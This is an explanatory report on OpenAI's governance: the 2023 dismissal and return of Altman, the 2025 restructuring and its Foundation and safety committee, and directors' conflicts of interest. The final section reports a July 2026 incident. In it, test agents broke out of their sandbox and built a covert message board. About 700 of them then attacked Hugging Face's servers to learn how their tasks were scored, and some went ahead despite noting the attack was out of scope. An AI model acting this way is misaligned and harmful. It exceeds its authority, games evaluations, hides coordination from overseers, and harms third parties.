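WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not oblige it to. The lawyers also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the directors' reasons. This is evidence that the directors were sincere, but the published summary includes no finding on whether Altman had misled them.

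Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shared the full report inside or outside the company. The board that hired WilmerHale also owed its existence to Altman's return, so its endorsement of him carries less weight than the lawyers' findings.

According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The directors tested their authority over a chief executive that weekend, with no dangerous system awaiting their decision. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how well they would have judged alarming test results in an emergency. The staff might also have reacted differently if engineers had just watched a model escape their control. Those engineers might have supported a board that wanted to stop,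 or they might have insisted that the results were ambiguous.

Safety still mattered to the directors' reasoning because they depended on Altman for information about OpenAI's models and could not oversee safety if they could not believe him. McCauley testified that she expected the stakes for safety to get much higher. According to the opening of Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's *New Yorker* investigation, reproduced in ephektikoi's *Link*, Sutskever grew more doubtful of Altman as he became convinced that OpenAI was close to AI that could rival or surpass people. Sutskever told another director that Altman should not "have his finger on the button".

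Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify as an expert. They asked him to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

### Why the right to dismiss did not hold

The board could dismiss Altman with four votes, but to run OpenAI without him it needed the cooperation of Microsoft and hundreds of people, none of whom it could compel. The table shows what each party could do from 18 to 21 November without anyone else's agreement.

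| Party | Could do alone | Could not do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board | Keep Altman out, name another chief executive, refuse to resign | Make the staff stay, or replace Microsoft's money and computing |
| An employee | Resign | Remove a director, or do much damage by leaving |
| Microsoft | Offer jobs to Altman and the staff | Vote on OpenAI's directors |
| Altman | Join Microsoft, start a rival, refuse to return | Reinstate himself |

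An employee who resigned alone would have given up a good job and probably changed nothing. The letter let employees threaten to leave together instead. Signing required little sacrifice, and each new signature made staying look riskier, because anyone who remained might soon be working for an empty company. Microsoft's offer also removed much of the ordinary risk of quitting.

Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, The American Bazaar reported. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft had wanted a contingency plan and clarity from the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported.

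His denial may be true, because Microsoft had leverage without making any demands. It had not yet delivered all the money it had promised, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI. Fortune (2023) quoted its writer Jeremy Kahn, who called the structure "basically a time bomb" because OpenAI had come to rely on one company for most of its cash and computing. But Microsoft also needed OpenAI. Microsoft's share price fell when the news broke, and Nadella had to reassure customers who used OpenAI's models.

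To avoid giving in, the directors appointed Shear and discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Dario Amodei in charge, but the merger did not happen. They were also under personal pressure. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*, reported Toner's claim that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the dispute.

A small calculation shows why even a director who cared only about the mission might settle. Let *W* be the value to the mission if the board refuses to give way and the staff stay, *V* the value if Altman returns under a new board, and *D* the value if the staff leave for Microsoft. If *p* is the probability that the staff stay, refusing is better only when:

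*pW* + (1 − *p*)*D* > *V*

which is the same as:

*p* > (*V* − *D*) / (*W* − *D*)

Suppose a director scores the outcomes as *W* = 10, *V* = 6 and *D* = 1 (invented numbers). She should refuse only if she thinks the staff have more than a 5 in 9 (about 56%) chance of staying. With roughly 96% of employees threatening to leave, she would probably settle.

Her score for *D* is low because the same people would carry on similar work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no authority over them. If the staff were instead likely to scatter among many employers, which would slow the research, a director who feared rapid progress might set *D* at 5. She would then need only a 20% chance that the staff would stay. Microsoft's offer therefore weakened the board by making a mass departure both more likely and worse for the mission.

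Nobody learned how many of the signatories would have left. Some might have found Microsoft's terms disappointing, or changed their minds after a few weeks under Shear. The directors could have waited to find out, but that would have risked the whole organization on a guess.

Altman himself has conceded that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a kind of governance failure. He made the remarks in a podcast clip that Musk's lawyers raised at the trial, according to California Insider. His own lawyer then had him clarify that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The directors therefore used their formal powers to the end, but finally used them to give up their own seats.

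### Superstakeholders and amoral drift

*Amoral Drift* attributes the board's defeat to the incentives of the people OpenAI depended on. The term comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who studied how publicly traded companies lose their social commitments over time.

Suppose a bidder wants to buy a company that runs a clean factory and raise its profits by letting the factory pollute. He offers shareholders $10 more per share than the market price. A woman who owns 1,000 of the company's 100 million shares would gain $10,000 by selling. She dislikes pollution, but her 0.001% of the shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she does not feel responsible and sells. Enough other shareholders reason the same way for the bidder to win. A board that expects such a bid may let the factory pollute first, so that no bidder can offer shareholders a higher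 profit. Hart and Zingales, like Weiss, think that directors also exaggerate their legal duty to maximise profit.

The proposed remedies move power away from ordinary shareholders. A founder can write the social purpose into the company's charter, keep shares with extra votes, or give control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had chosen the third option, but its board still could not prevent the chief executive it dismissed from returning.

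According to *Amoral Drift*, OpenAI had protected itself against ordinary shareholders when it needed protection from superstakeholders. A superstakeholder is an employee, partner or supplier whose stake in future profits gives it power over a company beyond its formal rights. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but employees can stop working and a cloud supplier can stop providing computers. A stake in the profits gives them a strong reason to use that power against a costly decision.

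AI startups need scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing before they earn enough to pay for them in cash, so they pay partly in equity, which creates superstakeholders. Equity changes people's attitude to risk. A researcher on a fixed salary gains little if a risky product succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, so she has reason to prefer caution. A researcher with a large block of shares might become rich if the product succeeds.

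The theory explains how a board that no shareholder could remove still lost control within days. It is less convincing about the employees' motives. Altman attributed their support to a shared mission when the podcaster Raj Shamani asked him about it in November 2026, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the share sale is not enough to rule it out. Because almost everyone signed, outsiders cannot compare employees who had large stakes with those who had small ones.

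*Amoral Drift* also assumes that salaried workers want a stable employer. By Monday, OpenAI was on its third chief executive since Friday morning, and bringing Altman back looked like the quickest way to restore order. An employee with no shares could have signed the letter for that reason. The letter would then show the staff's power but be weak evidence that they preferred profit to safety. WilmerHale's finding that the dispute did not concern safety or the pace of development supports the same conclusion.

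Sutskever's conduct is hard to explain with any simple theory. He helped to dismiss Altman despite his large stake in OpenAI, then signed the letter, expressed regret and voted to reinstate him. Money may have affected his reversal.

Better evidence of drift would come from OpenAI's decisions in the following years. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety there, testified that the company became more focused on products and that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had disbanded her team, which prepared for the risks of artificial general intelligence, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. This fits the theory, although managers may close a team for many reasons, and some of the change Campbell described began before November 2023.

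*Amoral Drift* considers ways to make employees' wealth depend less on risky growth. A company could award employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and employees would have a strong interest in the result. Awards also usually depend on about three years of performance, while the damage from a researcher's work might appear much later.

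A company could instead borrow money and pay its staff and suppliers in cash. Some scholars have proposed bonds that the company need not repay if it achieves its social goals, and others cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon those goals. Either kind of debt would make abandoning the goals expensive for shareholders, but it would be hard to find lenders who would accept such terms on the scale AI requires. *Amoral Drift* concludes that people who believe AI threatens society should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

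### Would a better-prepared board have won?

Many governance experts blamed the directors' methods. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling important stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's internal problems and not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

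The experts who spoke to MacLellan reached similar conclusions within days. Evan Epstein, who teaches law in San Francisco, was astonished that the board's chair had not known about the dismissal beforehand. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards, thought a larger board with more varied experience would have dealt better with partners and staff. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar, objected to announcing the news on a Friday afternoon because it left employees no time to talk it through with anyone. She thought that even if the directors were right to dismiss Altman, they might have endangered the mission by doing it badly.

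Nadella's testimony supports this criticism. He called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers from directors about their reasons. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

A more experienced board might have hired a law firm before the vote and given Altman a hearing. It could have called Nadella a few hours before the announcement, shown senior staff some of the evidence, and made sure that Murati, the interim chief executive, would defend the decision. The failure to secure her support was especially damaging. Murati had complained to the board about Altman's management and accepted his job, yet within three days she had signed the letter demanding his return. With her public support, the directors could have told the staff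 that one of the company's own leaders shared the board's concerns.

The directors had reasons for secrecy. According to Mowshowitz, Sutskever feared Altman enough to send his evidence as disappearing messages. Toner says Altman had already lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. If he had succeeded and an ally had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three. A long inquiry, or an early call to Microsoft, could have given him time to replace her.

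But the directors no longer needed surprise after noon on Friday, so that need cannot explain why they still had no persuasive account of their reasons on Sunday. They may have wanted to protect executives who had complained in confidence, or feared that Altman would sue. Either way, employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors who would not tell them what he had done.

Murati and Sutskever knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, and they still signed the letter. This is the strongest evidence that a better explanation would not have won the staff over. However, they signed on Monday, when the company seemed about to fall apart. If the board had had a careful plan and a known successor on Friday morning, they might have stood by the decision, and others might have followed them.

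A better board would therefore have had a fair chance of making the dismissal last. Companies whose staff own shares regularly replace founders and chief executives, usually without losing nearly all their staff. OpenAI's directors had an unusually difficult task because the company relied so heavily on one supplier, Microsoft, but they also wasted what support they had. But even a perfect plan would have needed Microsoft and the staff to accept the result. OpenAI's legal structure did not require their consent, and the directors behaved as if they did not need it.

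### Toner's view three years later

In November 2026, Nilay Patel asked Toner on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* whether she would vote the same way again. She said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reported the interview. Her answer is in slight tension with WilmerHale's finding that the board did not expect to destabilise the company, though the directors could have expected a painful week without expecting a revolt.

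When Patel asked about Altman's trustworthiness, Toner replied that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people with more perspectives. By that standard, replacing Altman with a more honest chief executive would have helped only a little.

Toner and McCauley called for outside rules in *The Economist* in 2024 after seeing OpenAI's own safeguards fail, according to BGR. Toner has since emphasized competitive pressure between companies more. WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 she praised OpenAI's decision to delay a model over safety concerns, but doubted that the public could rely on any developer to be careful with a rival close behind. She told SRF that companies should have to disclose how they make decisions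 and what risks they see, and let independent auditors test their systems and check their claims. An auditor who also reported to the directors could have given OpenAI's board in 2023 information that did not depend on Altman.

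## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the powers the nonprofit kept

OpenAI's nonprofit still had the legal right to run the company after its directors backed down in November 2023. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that right and have the nonprofit run charitable projects instead. Former employees, academics and the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to reconsider, and in October 2025 the company adopted a more limited change. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up much of its control over the business but kept the power to appoint the company's directors and to stop a model's release on safety grounds.

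### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders, including Altman, Brockman and Elon Musk, did not want a company that answered to shareholders, Google, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Donors gave $130.5 million, but by 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions for computers and staff. It therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it.

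Under the 100-fold cap on returns, someone who put $10 million into the subsidiary could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that. OpenAI expected a successful AGI to earn far more than the company would owe its investors, so the cap would have sent most of the money to the nonprofit.

An open letter from the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) collects the other safeguards from OpenAI's own statements. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own part of the business, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit would govern AGI, which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover. The Charter's "stop-and-assist" clause commits OpenAI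 to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission.

### Why OpenAI wanted to change it

OpenAI argued in a court filing that its structure made it harder to attract investors and staff because every major competitor could offer ordinary shares. Investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from some commitments, or let them take money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. The company also complained that the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

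OpenAI did need money. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company would use up $45 billion in cash that year and another $40 billion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would spend about $123 million more than it takes in each day, nearly as much as its donors gave in total.

But this explains only why OpenAI wanted to remove the cap. It could have removed that limit on investors' earnings and still left the nonprofit in control of decisions. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company had never explained why it had to change both the cap and nonprofit control.

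### Why the signatories would not accept a price

The letter's signatories included Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose theory of amoral drift seemed to fit OpenAI well. They also included Lucian Bebchuk, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and ten former OpenAI employees. The signatories argued that no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because a charity must use its assets for its own purpose, not just for any good cause. OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well for humanity, and they thought directing a leading developer served that purpose better than anything the nonprofit could buy. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

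A defender of the plan could reply that the nonprofit's control matters only while OpenAI remains a leading developer, and that if investors went elsewhere, OpenAI's caution would make little difference. The signatories argued that OpenAI's mission does not require it to win, since it could give its staff and computers to another developer. They added that OpenAI winning benefits humanity only if OpenAI is safer than its rivals, and that the main basis for its claim to be safer was the legal duty it wanted to drop.

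The claim that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control is probably too strong, because control of a failing company would do little for the mission. But later events support the narrower complaint that OpenAI did not need to end nonprofit control to raise money. The company removed the caps on investors' returns, let the nonprofit keep the power to appoint directors and, according to the investment researcher Sacra, reached a valuation of $852 billion in 2026. Investors evidently accepted a nonprofit parent, although some may have done so because they did not expect it to interfere.

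In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. That month, it responded to a petition against the restructuring in a letter to California's attorney general, saying that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so (OpenAI, 2025).

### The October agreements

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the first proposal and the final result. The table gives the main differences.

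| | Before | Proposed in December 2024 | Agreed in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints all directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
| Mission before profit | Always | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Cap expected to go | No cap |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |
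| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Perhaps 9–19% | About 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

The conditions are in two documents: a memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the nonprofit on 27 October, and a statement of no objection that Delaware issued the next day. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Both states agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI kept its promises, but neither endorsed it.

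The Foundation's control depends on its Class N shares. While it holds them, only its board can appoint directors to OpenAI Group PBC. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or, with limited exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors.

Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. Removal would be hard at present. If every share carried an equal vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour, which is impossible without Microsoft's support.

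The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares. Under the California memorandum, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move out of California. The memorandum doesn't explicitly list giving up the shares, but doing so would probably count as a change of control, and Delaware separately requires notice of significant governance changes. California's attorney general can't veto a plan under the notice requirement, but can use the 21 days to examine it at the Foundation's expense and go to court if necessary.

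The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide "safety and security issues", whereas an ordinary PBC's directors balance profit against the public purpose. The rule does not cover other subjects on which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying, and OpenAI has not published how it defines a safety or security issue. A director may not favour stockholders for their own sake, but she could still take profit into account on the grounds that OpenAI must earn more now to protect humanity later.

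The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee an effective right of approval. The memorandum does not mention halting a training run or halting the use of a model inside the company. The committee's power to require "mitigation measures" may cover both, but its full powers are set out in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not released.

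Several other terms were meant to make the Foundation better informed and more independent:

- The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one other director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, in the judgment of the PBC's own board.
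- The PBC must supply the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree the Foundation's board decides.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The PBC also had to adopt the mission stated in the nonprofit's founding documents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the last mention of safety from the mission statement on its tax form. That is an unfortunate signal from a company that had just promised to put safety first, but it does not change the founding documents or the directors' duties under the agreements.

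### Who owns OpenAI, and what the charity gave up

After the restructuring, the Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The Foundation can appoint every director despite its minority stake.

OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in October 2025. A tax filing obtained by *The New York Times* put it at $167 billion at the end of that year, according to the *Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated the stake at close to $200 billion.

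The charity exchanged a claim on extreme success for a larger share of ordinary success. To see the difference, let *C* be the total profit at which all investors and employees reach their caps, and *T* the total profit OpenAI eventually pays out. Assume that the nonprofit would have received 2% of profits up to *C* and everything above it, and ignore its right to extra shares under the new deal. Once *T* exceeds *C*, the old arrangement pays the charity more when:

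0.02*C* + (*T* − *C*) > 0.26*T*

which is the same as *T* > 1.32*C*.

Suppose *C* is $1 trillion (an invented figure). If OpenAI pays out $500 billion, the charity gets $10 billion under the old arrangement and $130 billion under the new one. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the charity gets about $4 trillion under the old arrangement and only $1.3 trillion under the new one. The restructuring thus gives the charity more money in most ordinary futures but less if superintelligence creates enormous wealth, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

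The right to extra shares reduces that loss by an undisclosed amount, but the Foundation receives them only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this condition could give the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, which makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft than it was in 2023. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A board that wanted to slow down would now have more possible suppliers, but it would also have a much larger spending commitment to meet.

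### Nine directors with two duties

The Foundation has eleven directors, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, serve only on the Foundation's board. The other nine also sit on the board of the PBC, the company the Foundation is supposed to supervise.

Each of the nine shared directors must serve the charity's mission when acting for the Foundation, but must balance that mission against profit when acting for the PBC. On safety and security, PBC directors must consider only the mission, so the two duties agree on whether a model is too dangerous to release. The duties can conflict over other decisions, such as a merger or a fundraising round.

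A hypothetical director named Marta sits on both boards. Tests show that a new model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it. Engineers need three months to fix this, a competitor will launch next week, and the company's bankers expect a delay to lower the share price by 5%. Marta believes the delay would protect the public.

If the PBC's board treats this as a safety decision, Marta must vote to delay without considering the share price. A stockholder who sued over the loss would have a weak case, because the PBC's charter requires directors to put the mission first on safety questions. But managers might call the fault a product quality issue and the launch date a commercial choice. Marta would then have to balance profit against the mission, and a court would probably accept either vote. Her duty therefore depends largely on who decides whether the delay is a safety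 question.

A 5% fall would also cut the Foundation's equity by about $7 billion at the year-end valuation, roughly 170 times what it gave in grants in 2025. As a PBC director, Marta must ignore this loss too, because the Foundation is a stockholder. As a Foundation director, she may be tempted to count it as $7 billion less for curing diseases, and so as a harm to the mission. Even Kolter and Christiano, who have no duty to the PBC's investors, could be tempted to do the same.

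Now suppose Marta loses her nerve and all nine directors vote to launch. The Foundation could dismiss them from the PBC's board, but the same nine people hold nine of the Foundation's eleven votes. Only the SSC could easily stop the release, and it may not be independent either. OpenAI had named four members to it by October 2025, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Only two directors serve the Foundation alone, so at least two of any four committee members must sit on both boards.

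There is a reasonable case for some overlap, because someone who attends the PBC's meetings and approves its budget is hard to keep uninformed, unlike the outside directors of 2023, who depended on Altman for information. But a director can get the information without taking on the second duty, as Kolter can through his right to attend those meetings. OpenAI could have given the same right to a majority of the Foundation's board.

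The nine directors must take annual training, provided by the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers, on their two sets of duties. This may help a conscientious director notice a conflict, but it will do little to sway one who has already decided which organization to favor.

The nonprofit's old board dismissed Altman, and Kolter has testified that the SSC formally asked for two model releases to be delayed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen therefore went too far when he called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. But the Foundation seems to see itself mainly as a donor. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation had no chief executive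 as of September 2026.

### The directors' other business interests

Serving on two boards is only one source of conflict. *OpenAI Report Card* lists personal investments in companies that deal with OpenAI, many of which came to light through Musk's lawsuit:

- Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the October agreements.
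- Altman has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI.
- Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is an official OpenAI partner.

Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are together worth more than $2 billion. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to examine his dealings before OpenAI goes public. Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI presents as customers on its website.

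None of this proves that OpenAI made a bad deal. Cerebras may have offered the best chips at the best price, and experienced executives often own shares in other technology companies. The usual remedy is for a director to disclose the interest and let others decide. The October agreements require OpenAI to have a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened with the Cerebras deal.

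These investments could affect safety decisions too. A halt to training would reduce OpenAI's demand for chips and electricity, and a delayed model could hurt a partner that planned to build on it. A director who owns part of a supplier may therefore lose money when OpenAI acts cautiously, even if he owns no shares in OpenAI.

OpenAI regards its outside directors as independent, and every director except Altman meets the narrow test of not working for the company. The October agreements also require that independent directors have no relationship that "could compromise their judgment", but the PBC's board decides whether its own members meet that test. During the restructuring, Altman denied reports that he would receive 7% of OpenAI.

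OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against strict AI rules, while OpenAI publicly asks for regulation. OpenAI said the couple acted in a personal capacity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). That may be true, but a company's president cannot easily separate his personal politics from its interests.

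### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

In May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI found that he had brought his claims too late. He lost for that reason, so the case did not settle whether turning the charity's work into a business betrayed its purpose.

The verdict rested on a missed deadline, so it did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful or wise, although it is sometimes treated as a vindication. It also does not bind the attorneys general, who were not suing. The trial's lasting contribution was to put Altman's investments and Kolter's account of the SSC on the public record.

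### Enforcement and the missing report

The two attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing the agreements. California can take disputes over its memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Both officials can also act against Foundation directors who neglect their charitable duties, for example by leaving reckless directors in charge of the PBC. The memorandum sets no penalties, so a court would have to choose the remedy.

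The Foundation can enforce its own rights against the PBC, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. Even if the other two, Kolter and Christiano, voted to act against the company, at least four of the nine would have to join them to make a majority.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta could have brought such a case against a company with no nonprofit parent, so the lawsuit is better evidence of the state's power over AI companies in general than of the strength of the October agreements.

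Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter, but those meetings are private. The annual report was supposed to tell the public how the company was serving its mission. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026 and does not seem to have done so by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" without naming a date, which gives OpenAI some room to argue that it is not late. Until it publishes one, outsiders will not know how it defines a safety decision or what resources the SSC receives.

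### What a stock-market listing could change

OpenAI filed confidential papers with the SEC in June 2026 for a stock market listing at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to Sacra. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety, and the company has told staff it is aiming for 2027.

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The PBC would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N shares, and the attorneys general would have to receive notice. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that those shares and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing, because new investors may ask for simpler terms, as earlier ones did.

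Selling new shares would also reduce the Foundation's percentage. If it fell from 26% to 20%, other stockholders could remove a director with about 83% of their votes instead of 90%. They still could not choose the replacement. But a director might hesitate to delay a model if she expected to lose her seat for it.

The daily share price would put more pressure on the board. Staff could see within minutes how much a delay had cost them, and could sell their shares more easily. The superstakeholders who defeated the board in 2023 would see more clearly what they stood to lose from caution. But a listed company must also disclose significant dealings with its directors and say which ones it considers independent. Investors would learn things about Altman's and Taylor's interests that the Foundation's beneficiaries have had to piece together from a lawsuit.

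## OpenAI's safety committee and the agent attack of July 2026

Less than nine months after the restructuring, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, but some employees had seen signs of trouble since May. The attack was the first serious test of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), through which the nonprofit still oversees safety.

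### Who knew about the warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

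The table follows the warnings as OpenAI describes them in its technical report.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
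| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found |
| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | No alert about the attack on Hugging Face | Left the tests running |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
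| 19–20 July | An alert led responders to the agents, and then to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |

Two groups of employees had seen the message board by the end of June, but OpenAI says neither its existence nor its importance was apparent to the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July. They repaired the service, which unintentionally erased the board, and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built another board.

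ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so at the time of the 27 June advice, the on-call staff may have taken hostile-looking activity for a normal part of the test. But they had traced the activity to a channel between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI has not named the people who gave the advice or said whether anyone senior reviewed it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that weak escalation contributed to the attack and that some early signs should have triggered a response sooner.

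OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which scan the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate probably makes the monitors look somewhat better than they are, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the attack to improve how well they detect this kind of behaviour.

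In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. The team received an alert on 19 July, but it concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network. By then the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for six days and public for three. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken longer to learn that it was responsible.

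### The scale of the attack

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

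Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible or close to it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring software would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check the method, so the attack did not raise their scores.

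Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Others continued anyway. One paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

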